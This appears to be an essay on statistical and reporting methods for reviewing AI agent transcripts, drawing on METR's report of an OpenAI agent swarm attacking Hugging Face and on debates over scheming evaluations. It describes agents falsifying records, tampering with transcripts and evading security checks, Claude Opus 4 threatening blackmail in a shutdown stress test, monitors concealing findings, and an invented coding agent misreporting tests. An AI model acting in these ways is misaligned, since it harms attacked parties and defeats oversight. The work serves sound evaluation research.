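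A standard approximation shows how much each source contributes. Let f be the flagged rate, n the number of transcripts the judge labelled, a the number of known cases in the validation set, and b the number of known clean transcripts in that set. Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity.

variance of π ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/a + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With n = 10,000 and a = b = 200, the specificity term accounts for about 97% of the variance. Running the judge on another 10,000 transcripts would hardly help, and neither would labelling more real cases, which are usually the hardest to find. The evaluator needs more clean transcripts, but the number required is impractical. Measuring a specificity of 0.98 to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 8,400 of them, nearly as many as the whole set.

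For rare behaviour, reading the 300 flagged transcripts and a sample of the rest is usually better than relying on the correction. The correction is more useful for common outcomes. If the same judge marks 60% of transcripts as successes, the corrected rate is 65.9%, and lowering the specificity by one percentage point reduces it only to 65.5%.

A judge may also have different error rates on different models' transcripts, which can distort comparisons between models. Suppose it flags 3% of each of two models' runs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 on both but a specificity of 0.98 on one and 0.97 on the other. The true prevalence is then 1.1% for the first model and zero for the second. An evaluator who applies the same error rates to both will estimate the same prevalence for each.

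*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that evaluators must justify using the same judge error rates for different models. It recommends comparing the judge's quality across models, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A large difference, or an interval for the difference that excludes zero, is a strong warning against shared rates. The paper also says evaluators should state which kinds of randomness an interval covers. It finds that a small remaining bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

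### Testing two claims from the Hugging Face report

METR published enough detail for readers to recalculate some of its results. One of these came from a check on whether its roughly 1,300 transcripts covered the agents that used the message board. The investigators drew 100 random messages, excluding files, and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

The search found the exact action for 93 messages. METR believes another six also came from agents in its set, although the action was missing, for example because the transcript ended too early. It concludes that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board.

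For a result of 99 out of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval has a lower bound of about 94.6%, and the one-sided lower bound is 95.3%. "Well over 95%" fairly describes METR's best estimate, but the sample is too small to establish it at the usual level of confidence.

The published table also lists seven messages with a known agent but no known action, not six, and its rows add up to 101. This inconsistency barely affects the bound, since 100 of 101 also gives about 94.6%. METR may have corrected the table, so anyone quoting the check should look at the current version.

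How certain METR was of each author matters more. The table describes five of those seven attributions as likely and two as clear. Counting only the 93 exact matches and the two clear attributions gives 95 of 100, with a lower bound of 88.7%. This is probably too strict, because agents usually signed their messages with consistent names, but it shows roughly how much the result depends on the uncertain attributions.

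The check also sampled messages rather than agents. An agent that posted 500 messages was far more likely to appear in the sample than one that posted a single message, and an agent that only read the board could not appear at all. METR correctly worded its claim as a share of activity, and the result does not show that the set contained more than 95% of the agents. Many transcripts in the set also had gaps, so METR puts the recorded share of board activity at a bit over 90%.

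An earlier version of this check had already given the investigators reason to suspect that most of the relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. On their second visit, they found that 15 of 100 random messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those 15 to the 285 transcripts they then had. The exact interval for three in 15 is 4% to 48%.

But OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15, so the first search had missed half of them. The interval had allowed only for sampling error. Six in 15 gives an interval of 16% to 68%, which would not have ruled out a majority. OpenAI then settled whether it was a majority by using about 300 messages, of which it traced 25%, with an interval of about 20% to 30%. METR thinks the true share was slightly higher because the search still missed some.

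The second published claim concerns time. The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. The investigators looked for moments when an agent learned the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They then estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took the same amount of time.

To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and measured the error. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours.

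The test includes many cases, but METR points out that known times tend to be close together. An agent that checks the clock several times in a few minutes produces several easy test cases, while one that works for hours without checking produces almost none. The test therefore measures accuracy mainly where the method has the most information. It provides little evidence about long gaps, or about the beginning and end of a transcript, where there is a known time on one side at most, and adding more cases selected in the same way would not fix this.

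The investigators also asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the transcript showed the time, and the times were accurate to within seconds. The other ten fell between known times, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. This is better evidence about ordinary actions, but ten good results are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and none of the 20 actions came before the first known time or after the last.

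METR expects small errors in most of the relevant places, but says some time estimates could be off by hours. That is accurate enough for a chart of activity by day, but not always for deciding which agent did something first. One case of falsification seemed to have happened before the message board existed. METR thinks this is wrong and suggests a bad timestamp as one possible explanation.

### Where the formulas fail

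All these calculations assume that evaluators drew transcripts at random from the set they want to describe. Evaluators often choose them by keyword instead. For example, METR's 7% figure for transcripts with falsified entries is a rate among agents that a search picked out for using the message board. No formula can convert it into a rate for all the agents OpenAI started, because the search excluded nearly all the others.

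A keyword search can still serve as the first part of a two-part sample. If 40 transcripts contain the word "hack" and ten of them show cheating, the 25% applies only to transcripts with that word. If people also read a random sample of the other transcripts, they can estimate how many show cheating in the whole set. They can't do this with transcripts picked because they looked interesting, since nobody knows how likely each one was to be picked. Dubois and colleagues encourage this sort of exploration as a way to find out what to look for, but say it is not sufficient to establish rigorous evidence.

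Cases and errors also tend to cluster. Suppose people read 300 transcripts, ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and find no cheating. If an agent behaves much the same way on every attempt at a task, the 300 transcripts contain little more information than 30. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of transcripts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 transcripts contain as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 5.5% instead of 1%.

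Drawing individual transcripts at random from the whole set avoids this problem for claims about that set, but not for claims about new tasks, because a set of 30 tasks has only 30 chances to include one that invites cheating. Validation sets have the same weakness. If all 200 clean transcripts come from four tasks, the measured specificity may be badly wrong for a fifth. METR's completeness check also contains a small example of clustering, since both messages lost when an agent's computer was reset came from the same agent.

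Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare events. If one transcript in 10,000 shows something serious, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. METR's sweep found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to the misconduct. If three of the 1,300 transcripts contained such an agent, a random sample of 100 would have had about a one in five chance of including any of them. A scanner with mediocre recall is usually much better than a random sample at finding such episodes, even though its results can't be used to estimate a rate.

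If each transcript takes 100 hours to read, as in the earlier illustration, 300 clean readings would take 15 working years. Reading random passages is faster, but then the bound applies to passages, not to whole transcripts. If an agent cheats in one of a transcript's thousand passages, someone who reads ten of them at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. A reader could therefore find hundreds of clean passages even if the agent cheated in every transcript.

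Concealment is harder to deal with because it can distort the evidence without changing the calculation. The rule of three relies on careful readers recognizing misconduct. If an agent has falsified its record well enough, the reader will count the transcript as clean, and 300 clean readings will put an upper bound only on the rate of visible misconduct. An estimate of recall doesn't correct for this if it comes from cases that people could recognize.

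A reviewing model that conceals what it finds is a more manageable problem. Its measured recall may be misleading, because it could label a validation set honestly and still omit damaging material elsewhere. But a person can randomly select unflagged transcripts without the model's help and read them. If the model has hidden cases in 1% of them, someone who carefully reads 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The random chunks that METR's investigators read could have served as a small check of this kind, but METR does not report what share of them contained something the analysis agents had missed.

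## How to mark anecdotes, quotations and counts that nobody verified

Even with a good sampling plan, evaluators usually have some material that no person has checked, such as a striking episode in an analysis agent's write-up or a count from an unvalidated scanner. They can leave it out, or publish it and tell readers it is unverified. METR published a good deal of such material in its report on the Hugging Face attack and marked it in several ways, some of which worked better than others.

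### Marks for paraphrase and doubt

Readers expect a quotation to give someone's exact words, and METR often couldn't offer that. Its private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased others in curly braces, and used angle brackets within them to mark its reading of any part it was unsure about. For example, in "{I'll tell the board that I <solved this problem>, this will help my peers}", the agent clearly meant to post something useful, but "solved this problem" is METR's guess.

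The two marks show separately whether the quoted words are original and whether the writer understood them, because an exact quotation can still be unclear. METR, for example, quoted one message between agents word for word and said in a footnote that it did not know what two of the phrases meant.

Square brackets in METR's notation can mark a redaction, an omission or the tone of a passage, as in "[Excitement]", a use METR does not explain. METR also gives two paraphrases of one agent's reaction to a successful test. In one, the command "returned immediately, as stated". In the other, it "returned immediately <rather than sleeping>, as stated". Someone who reads only the first won't learn that METR had trouble with part of the passage. The difference is harmless here, but a mark of doubt can easily disappear when a writer reuses a quotation.

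Readers also can't tell from angle brackets what else a passage might mean. In one case, METR said in a footnote that its reading was particularly uncertain and described a different plan the agent may have had. This is more useful than the brackets alone because readers can see whether the alternative would change the conclusion.

METR wrote that in another passage the agent seemed unsure whether its approach would work, but left out the original words and a full paraphrase to avoid "a false sense of precision". That description is still a very short paraphrase, and readers have nothing to compare it with.

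METR applied the same reasoning to a chart of the agents' activities. An analysis agent drew up 56 subcategories of work, and a second model sorted the messages into them. The second model seemed very unreliable at distinguishing tampering with transcripts from interfering with the scorer, so METR merged the two into one category that is less informative but easier to defend.

Elsewhere in the report, METR says that more than 15% of one coordinator's assignments concerned tampering with transcripts, and that a somewhat smaller share of overall activity on the message board did. The second statement seems to depend on the same distinction that the classifier drew badly, and METR does not say whether it had a better source.

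### A general caveat or a label at each claim

METR says in its limitations section that analysis agents compiled and summarized a number of the anecdotes, and that the investigators could not read the transcripts deeply enough to verify what happened. This disclosure is candid but doesn't identify which anecdotes are affected, so someone who later reads about a particular agent can't tell whether a person confirmed the story.

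METR labels some claims individually. It writes that "an analysis agent claimed" to know the main reasons why agents did not alert anyone to the misconduct. It also describes an agent that wanted to seem "less suspicious", and notes that, according to an analysis agent, this meant less suspicious to an automated filter, not to a person. In other footnotes, METR says it pieced one message together from two fragments and lost track of which agent had written a certain passage.

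METR adds that it saw many passages very similar to the one it lost track of. Readers therefore don't need to rely on that quotation to accept the general point that agents sometimes set off false alarms by accident. They could not have learned this from a single caveat covering all the anecdotes.

The labelling is uneven, though. METR writes that "we found" at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, and only a footnote explains that a classifier produced the figure. "Found" therefore covers both what people observed and a model's output. Similarly, one heading presents it as fact that agents frequently reasoned about evading automated security checks, while the text below attributes the claim to GPT-5.6 Sol.

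The most serious mismatch is in a table of message types. METR lists 351 messages that agents had set up to be sent automatically when the scorer ran, but says in the appendix that it expects most of them to be false positives. The same table lists 24,778 messages addressed to particular agents, which METR suspects is a significant undercount. Both numbers look like exact totals, which METR could have avoided by adding "mostly false positives" to the first and "probably too low" to the second.

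### Hedges lost in retelling

METR's summary says that 700 agents "went on to participate in the attack". The appendix says the figure comes from a classifier sweep, which "indicated that roughly 700 agents participated". The sweep also counted agents whose activities clearly served the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. The summary omits that the count is approximate, that a model did the counting, and that the definition of participation was broad.

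Later accounts repeat the summary. In a thread about the findings, METR and Redwood wrote that "700 agents joined". Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, wrote that roughly 700 agents participated in attacks on Hugging Face. He kept the approximation but did not mention in that sentence that an AI model had counted the agents. A better summary would have been "by an AI model's count, about 700 agents took part in the attack or supported it". It is longer, but a journalist could copy it and include the source of the count without finding the appendix.

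The reported number of agents that considered alerting a person also changed. METR's written report gives three to six real examples among roughly 1,300 transcripts. The version "about six of 1,200" comes from Ajeya Cotra's interview in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, where she said that a classifier sweep across 1,200 transcripts had found "half a dozen instances" of an agent even thinking of notifying humans. She mentioned the classifier, but she gave only the top of the range and a slightly smaller total.

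Three in 1,300 is 0.23%, and six in 1,200 is 0.5%, so the rate in the retelling is about twice METR's lowest estimate. This makes little difference to Cotra's point that such thoughts were very rare. The bigger problem is that "about six of 1,200" sounds like the total number of cases, when Cotra had described only those a search found. The search may have missed others, and METR did not report the search's recall.

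Two other examples come from the authors themselves. METR was unsure whether one agent had gone through with an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, and wrote that the agent "ultimately appears to decide" to do so. In the interview, Cotra said the agent "ultimately decides to go through with it". The thread says "we analyzed agents' reasons for joining the attack" and gives the most common one, without mentioning that analysis agents had assigned the reasons or that nobody had carefully checked them.

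People also lose track of denominators when they repeat a figure. Dwarkesh Patel began to recall Cotra's figure as 90% of the agents active on the message board, and she interrupted to say it applied to the time of the attack. Over the whole period, 700 of 1,200 agents would be 58%. Cotra was there to correct him, but people reading a written report have no one to correct them in this way.

It would be unfair to expect every footnote in a conversation or a short post, and Cotra was frank in the same interview about how heavily the investigators had relied on Sol. But people repeat the short versions, and they are more likely to keep a hedge if it is short and in the main sentence. The two counts slightly support this. METR mentioned the classifier in its main passage on alerting humans, and Cotra mentioned it too. For the 700 attackers, METR put that detail in the appendix, and the retellings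 left it out. However, the range of three to six was also in the main passage, and Cotra still reduced it to one number.

### The dispute over anecdotal evidence

Researchers were arguing about anecdotes well before the Hugging Face attack. *Lessons from a Chimp*, an AISI paper published by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues in July 2025, criticized "scheming" evaluations, which test whether AI models will secretly act against people's wishes. It argued that many of them "hinge on anecdotal evidence", lack hypotheses and control conditions, and lead to exaggerated interpretations. It compared them to 1970s research in which scientists, excited by the prospect of talking to apes, misinterpreted anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports these criticisms and the replies.

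In a much-discussed Anthropic evaluation, researchers gave AI models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the team had deliberately closed off the model's milder options until the harmful one looked best. He wanted to show people the risks and thought a shocking demonstration was the best way to do it. He also pointed out that the model could still have accepted being replaced.

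His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had always made very clear that this was a stress test and not normal use. Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote the Hugging Face report, objected that the criticism lumped his work in with weaker studies. But Summerfield and colleagues had credited his 2024 study with a strong control condition and acknowledged that not all their criticisms applied to every paper.

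The criticism also lost some of its qualifications in retelling. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI czar, said the paper showed that the evaluations used a flawed method designed to produce headlines. But Summerfield and colleagues had called for more rigorous methods because they thought the risks should be taken seriously.

Lynch's defence works for a claim about what a model can do under certain conditions. One example is enough for that, if the model produced the threat. The example doesn't show how likely the behaviour is, what conditions make it more likely or what causes it. José Orallo of Cambridge University told Transformer that these are the right questions for safety. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, accepted frightening demonstrations as a way to persuade policymakers, but wanted people to treat them separately from scientific measurement.

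In their log-analysis guide, Dubois and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to report statistics for the whole set and to use illustrative examples "only for communication, not conclusions". They cite *Lessons from a Chimp* on the danger of relying on anecdotes. The two works are not independent, since Dubois and two of the guide's other authors also co-wrote the earlier paper. Orallo also co-wrote the guide.

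The rule, taken literally, is too strict for an incident report, which has to establish that particular things happened. It makes more sense for conclusions about how common or typical a behaviour is.

Both sides of this dispute mostly accepted that the episodes had occurred. They agreed that Claude had written the threat and disagreed only about what it meant. Lynch's argument therefore doesn't justify publishing unverified anecdotes as demonstrations, because those episodes may not have occurred. The complaint that researchers steered the model towards a dramatic result is much weaker in OpenAI's case, since nobody there set out to make agents attack Hugging Face. Selection is still a problem, because the investigators mostly saw the episodes that a model had judged most interesting.

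### Omit, caveat or label

The simplest policy is to omit every anecdote that nobody has verified. Readers can't check most anecdotes, and they tend to remember a vivid story after they have forgotten the caveat. The stories analysis agents pick out may also be more likely to contain errors, because a misreading can make an ordinary event look remarkable. Omission suits a short evaluation report, where a person could check the best few examples in an afternoon.

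This policy would have removed much of the Hugging Face report's account of how the agents worked together, along with leads that OpenAI, or anyone else with access to the transcripts, could follow up. An evaluator who omits material should at least say so, as METR did with the passage it declined to paraphrase. Otherwise, readers may think the search found nothing.

A general caveat allows the evaluator to publish more. It is the best place to describe faults that affect everything, such as Sol's tendency to side with the agent it was reading about, because a label on a single anecdote can't show that the whole selection is slanted. If the investigators don't know which stories are wrong, a general caveat is also more honest than labels that imply they do know. Readers would probably ignore a warning repeated fifty times, and a general caveat avoids that repetition.

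When someone quotes an anecdote from a report, a caveat in the limitations section doesn't come with it. Such a caveat also doesn't distinguish stories that a person checked line by line from those a person knows only from a model's summary, even though the evaluator usually knows which is which.

Labelling each anecdote shows readers whether anyone has verified it. The writer also has to ask who read the transcript behind each one, and will cut some anecdotes as a result. The main drawback is the record-keeping. Another is that if the writer forgets a label, readers will assume the claim has been checked.

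A combination is probably best for a long investigation. The evaluator can label each anecdote and important count, use the general caveat for faults they all share, and omit an unverified story if it contains a serious accusation or if nobody is sure what the passage means. If a serious accusation is important enough to publish, a person should read the transcript first.

### One finding at each level of review

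Suppose an evaluator runs a coding agent on 2,000 attempts at software tasks and suspects the agent sometimes claims to have passed tests it never ran. The following table shows what the evaluator could write after each kind of review. The example and its numbers are invented.

| Review | What the evaluator can write |
|---|---|
| Score only | The agent passed 1,240 of 2,000 attempts, according to the automated grader. Nobody has reviewed the transcripts. |
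| Search by rule | In 61 of 2,000 transcripts, the final message contains "all tests pass" but a search found no test command. Nobody has read these transcripts. |
| LLM judge | An LLM judge read all 2,000 transcripts and labelled 48 as containing a false claim about testing. No person has checked the labels. |
| Automated summary | According to an analysis agent, the agent in run 417 gave up on the tests and then reported that they had passed (messages 212–219). The analysis agent chose this run as the clearest of the 48. No person has checked its account. |
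| Spot check of the passage | In run 417, the agent reported that all tests had passed (message 219). A reviewer read messages 200–225, which an analysis agent had pointed out, and saw no test run there. |
| Full reading | In run 417, the agent reported that all tests had passed (message 219), but the transcript records no test run. One reviewer read the whole transcript, which an analysis agent had chosen as the clearest of 48. |
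| Full reading of every flagged transcript | Reviewers read all 48 transcripts that the judge had flagged and confirmed a false claim about testing in 39. They did not read the other 1,952. |
| Random sample added | Reviewers also read 200 of the other 1,952 transcripts, chosen at random, and found one more case. We estimate about 49 cases among the 2,000 (95% range 40 to 93). |

The spot check confirms that the agent made the claim but not that the claim was false, because the agent could have run the tests at message 90. A short passage is often enough to confirm what an agent wrote, but a reviewer has to read the whole transcript to confirm that the agent never did something. Even then, "the transcript records no test run" is safer than "the agent ran no tests", since part of the record may be missing.

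None of these sentences describes the agent as lying, which would require evidence that it knew the claim was false, perhaps from its chain of thought. If the evaluator cites such a passage, readers need to know whether the words are original or paraphrased, and whether a person or a model wrote any paraphrase.

In a summary, the evaluator could shorten the fourth entry to "an analysis agent reported one such case, which nobody has checked". If there isn't room to say that nobody has checked the case, it should be left out of the summary.

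Parts of this scheme are already in use. METR marks paraphrases and doubtful readings, attributes some claims to analysis agents and explains in general terms how it chose passages. Scanners built with Inspect Scout can return numbered references to messages. Dubois and colleagues give an example in which the scanner's explanation is that the agent "initially refused at M3 but continued at M7". They also advise people to note where they saw a pattern while exploring transcripts.

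The proposal to state the reference, who read the transcript and the method of selection together for each anecdote goes beyond both works, as do the wording in the table and the rule for summaries. METR reports no test of whether readers understood its brackets, and we don't yet know whether fuller labels would make people repeat findings more accurately.

Evaluators would have to record these details as they work, because recovering them a week later may be impossible. METR could not look up missing details once it had left OpenAI's premises, and it says it no longer remembers some of the sweeps from its first visit. Saving a transcript number and a reviewer's name when an anecdote first goes into the notes takes a few seconds.

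## Reporting standards and what outsiders can check

An evaluator who has kept such records still has to decide how much of them to publish. If a finding comes from automated review, readers need to know how many transcripts people read, how they chose them, and how often the reviewing model was wrong when people checked it. Researchers and government bodies have written several standards for evaluation reports, but an evaluator could fully comply with some of them without disclosing any of this information.

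### What the standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It sets out 28 criteria for model reports, the documents in which developers describe the safety tests of a new model. Its eight authors included staff of METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research group GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

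A developer who follows STREAM names the model that graded the answers, describes any changes to it and explains how the grading worked. The developer also states whether anyone compared the automated grader with people or other automated graders. If people did the grading, readers should learn who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. Readers should also get an example question with a response, and find out how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before the model's release. Stating how long they had would be useful in any report on partly read transcripts, since METR left several write-ups almost unread for lack of time.

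The question about comparing graders is easy to satisfy. A developer can answer it by reporting that two automated graders agree, but Pilditch and colleagues pointed out that both can still be wrong. A developer can also answer it by admitting that nobody made a comparison. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they designed STREAM to rate the reporting, not the evaluation itself.

The checklist also has no entry for reading transcripts to find out how a model reached its answers. This omission hardly matters for multiple-choice questions but matters a lot for agents. McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Evaluators often test agents in those fields, so an extension would need entries on transcript review.

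*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gathers scores others have already published, from many sources, and shows readers which supporting details are missing. The tool is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a research group. The team based it on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who run or use evaluations. It is also voluntary, and evaluators can leave fields blank.

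The framework behind the tool has headings for scoring, validation and run logging. The tool displays four signals: whether the settings needed to repeat a test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with other results. A reader can learn from these whether anyone published the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, but not whether anyone read a transcript.

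Reuel and colleagues limited the fields to items likely to appear in published material, because few evaluators adopted earlier forms that they had to fill in by hand. This makes sense for a tool that covers thousands of models. But it is a poor way to introduce a new kind of disclosure, because a number that evaluators don't already publish won't get a field.

Among existing advice, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's blog post *What information should AI evaluators share?* comes closest to asking for the missing numbers. The post is part of a series by members of an international network of government evaluation bodies and has no legal force. It recommends that evaluators who use an LLM judge publish the judge's prompt and model version and disclose "the manner and extent of human auditing". It gives the example of a judge that counts refusals and skews the total by repeatedly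 making the same kind of mistake.

On a generous reading, "manner and extent" covers both how many transcripts people read and how they chose them. But an evaluator could write only "staff spot-checked the judge's labels" and claim to have complied.

The post's advice on confidence intervals has a similar weakness. It recommends them for almost all evaluations and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. That interval accounts only for the choice of questions. If a judge graded the answers and passed 98% of the correct ones but also half of the wrong ones, the score corrected for those error rates would be about 69%, below the entire interval.

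| | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | Canadian post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind anyone? | No | No | No |
| Automated grading | Model, changes to it and grading process | Scoring rule and run settings | Judge's prompt and model version |
| Number of transcripts people read | No entry in the checklist | Not among the four signals | "Extent" of human auditing |
| How people chose them | No entry in the checklist | Not among the four signals | "Manner" of human auditing |
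| Reviewer's measured error | Whether anyone compared the grader with people or other graders | Not among the four signals | Possible errors from automated measurement, with no particular figure required |
| Evaluator's conflicts of interest | No entry in the checklist | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the result | Yes |

An evaluator could fill the gaps in the middle rows with two or three sentences. Measuring the error takes more work because someone has to label a validation set first, but an evaluator who hasn't done that can say so.

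The Canadian post refers readers to two American documents: NIST 800-2, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a report template from CAISI, which is part of NIST. The Canadian post says its own proposals are consistent with NIST's. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes its work with AISI and other evaluators on a joint paper about building and validating scanners. This is advice on reviewing transcripts, and CAISI's post sets no rule for what to publish about the review.

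Outside evaluators have made proposals too, though neither of the two described here obliges a developer to cooperate. McCaslin and colleagues mention Audit Cards, a 2025 suggestion by Staufer and colleagues that evaluators report their resources, access to data and any independent review of their work. In July 2026, METR published a proposal on how independent researchers could investigate an AI incident, what access they might need and how they should share their findings.

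### The European code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting, according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a page that reproduces their statement. AI developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the chapter is tied to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is law. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

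The chapter appears to go further than STREAM or the Canadian post on raw evidence. Its provisions on model reports seem to require at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the EU's AI Office requests them. Anyone relying on this duty should check the chapter's exact wording.

Random selection would prevent a developer from picking its five most flattering transcripts. But even if all five were clean, the behaviour could still occur in up to 45% of transcripts at 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three for larger samples. An official could see what the runs look like and perhaps notice a broken grader, but could not confirm a rate.

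### What developers report in practice

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three model reports with STREAM. The reports were OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. At least one report fully met each of eight criteria. For another eight, the best report met the criterion only partly. No report met the other seven, which included giving example questions, describing in full how the evaluators drew out the model's best performance, and stating what evidence would have disproved the developer's conclusions.

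Individual evaluations scored lower than this combined result. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one o3 test but only 8 of 22 on another. The best result on a Claude 4 test was 11 of 23, and the best on a Gemini test was 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria in their results but 28 in their method. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, which may explain the difference. The total used affects the headline result, because 16 criteria are 70% of 23 but 57% of 28.

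All three researchers had co-written STREAM, so they were measuring developers against their own standard. But two of them scored most evaluations independently, the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of their time, so the average developer was probably doing worse. Those reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether the standard has changed anything.

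One of their examples shows how much an omitted detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. The test's designers later ran both models on the harder version they recommend, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI said it had used the single-answer version but didn't explain how this might affect the result, so a reader could easily have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

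The survey by Reuel and colleagues is much larger but covers each result in less detail. It includes 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, although the paper's introduction gives the last figure as 101,955. Each entry is a combination of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method. Of these combinations, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. One missing setting is enough to count, so this figure doesn't show how much is usually missing. The documentation figure gives a better idea of that, as the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information the tool checks for.

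Where a developer and an outside organization had both reported a result, the developers' reports contained none of the settings, while the outside organizations' reports contained 16.6% of them.

Few of these results have had any outside check, since only one party reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Among groups of scores from more than one organization, 51.9% contained scores that differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. These groups are a small and probably atypical part of the whole, and their scores may differ because the organizations used different settings, not because one made a mistake. Readers can't tell which without knowing the settings.

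The survey can also miss published details, because its benchmark descriptions come from a tool that uses a language model to extract information from catalogues, code repositories and papers. If the model misses a detail, the field stays blank, just as it would if the developer had never published it. True completeness may therefore be somewhat higher than 10.7%, though the model would have to have missed a great many details for it to be high.

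Neither survey measured how many evaluators disclose the number of transcripts people read. Many evaluators omit the temperature setting, even though it is a single number and usually isn't secret, so they probably don't report how many transcripts they read any more often.

### What outsiders can do with released transcripts

Readers can use published transcripts to answer questions that nobody thought to put on a checklist. For example, CAISI could not have learned from scores alone that other evaluators had run SWE-bench Verified offline.

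To check a finding from automated review, an outsider needs the transcripts, the scanner's instructions, the name and version of the model behind it, and preferably the human labels used to test it. CAISI describes Inspect Scout as open source, so an outsider can inspect how it works and run the same kind of scan. Transect, AISI's tool for breaking down long agent runs, could give evaluators a common set of labels. But without the transcripts, an outsider can use these tools only to test the method, not to check the evaluator's finding about a particular agent.

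If an evaluator can release only some of the transcripts, a random sample is much more useful to outsiders than a selection of good examples. Suppose a judge has mislabelled 10% of the transcripts in a set. A random release of 30, with the judge's labels attached, has a 96% chance of containing at least one mistake, and an outsider who reads all 30 can roughly estimate the error rate. The outsider couldn't do this with 30 transcripts chosen as illustrations. But an evaluator could discard an embarrassing random sample and draw another. To prevent this, the evaluator could publish a numbered list of all runs and let the outsider choose the numbers.

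The public can check very little of the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts and said they were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they couldn't confirm this without direct access to OpenAI's systems. The public report includes thirty raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, along with paraphrases and some messages from the board. If the excerpts are genuine, they show what particular agents wrote, but readers can't use them to check the report's percentages.

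METR published a lot about its methods, including some of the exact search patterns behind its count of automatic messages to the board. Outsiders can look for flaws in the patterns but can't run them on the messages, which aren't public. Even with the data, they couldn't fully repeat the analysis, because some of the work used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had supplied without its usual restrictions. OpenAI also told METR that it had deactivated the main model behind the attack and then closed it to its own researchers, so nobody can put new questions to it.

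### Reasons for withholding

Evaluators and developers keep transcripts private mainly to avoid publishing dangerous information, leaking test answers or giving away trade secrets.

The strongest reason to withhold transcripts is that a successful test on weapons or hacking can produce working instructions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that publishing everything about a test of a model's safeguards would give readers what amounts to a manual for defeating them. It advises evaluators to describe how they built and checked the dataset, and perhaps to invent harmless examples, but to share the sensitive details only with developers, governments and other vetted parties.

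As a further step, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the omitted details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the model report. Reed and colleagues gave developers full credit for a missing detail if such a statement covered it. This can work well, but its value depends on what the independent body did. A statement that it "received" the details is worth much less than one that it checked them and found the developer's description accurate.

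Test answers are a concern because developers train models on text from the internet. Once a benchmark is public, later models may have been trained on it, and their scores no longer show how they would do on new problems. Transcripts carry the same risk, because they normally contain the task and may contain the solution. The Canadian post recommends that evaluators hold back part of every test set, but says this substantially reduces the risk only if that part is large. This is a much stronger argument against releasing every transcript than against releasing a few. Reed and colleagues argue that one example question gives readers a good idea of a private test with little downside. They apply this to Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, where readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something.

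Trade secrecy is the reason for withholding material that outsiders can least easily assess, because only the company knows what the secret is. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI limited the raw excerpts on these grounds. It also removed part of one agent's name, some numbers, and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. A competitor might well learn something from a large amount of a model's raw reasoning, but I find it harder to see what it could learn from part of an agent's name. OpenAI may have an explanation that it couldn't give without revealing the secret.

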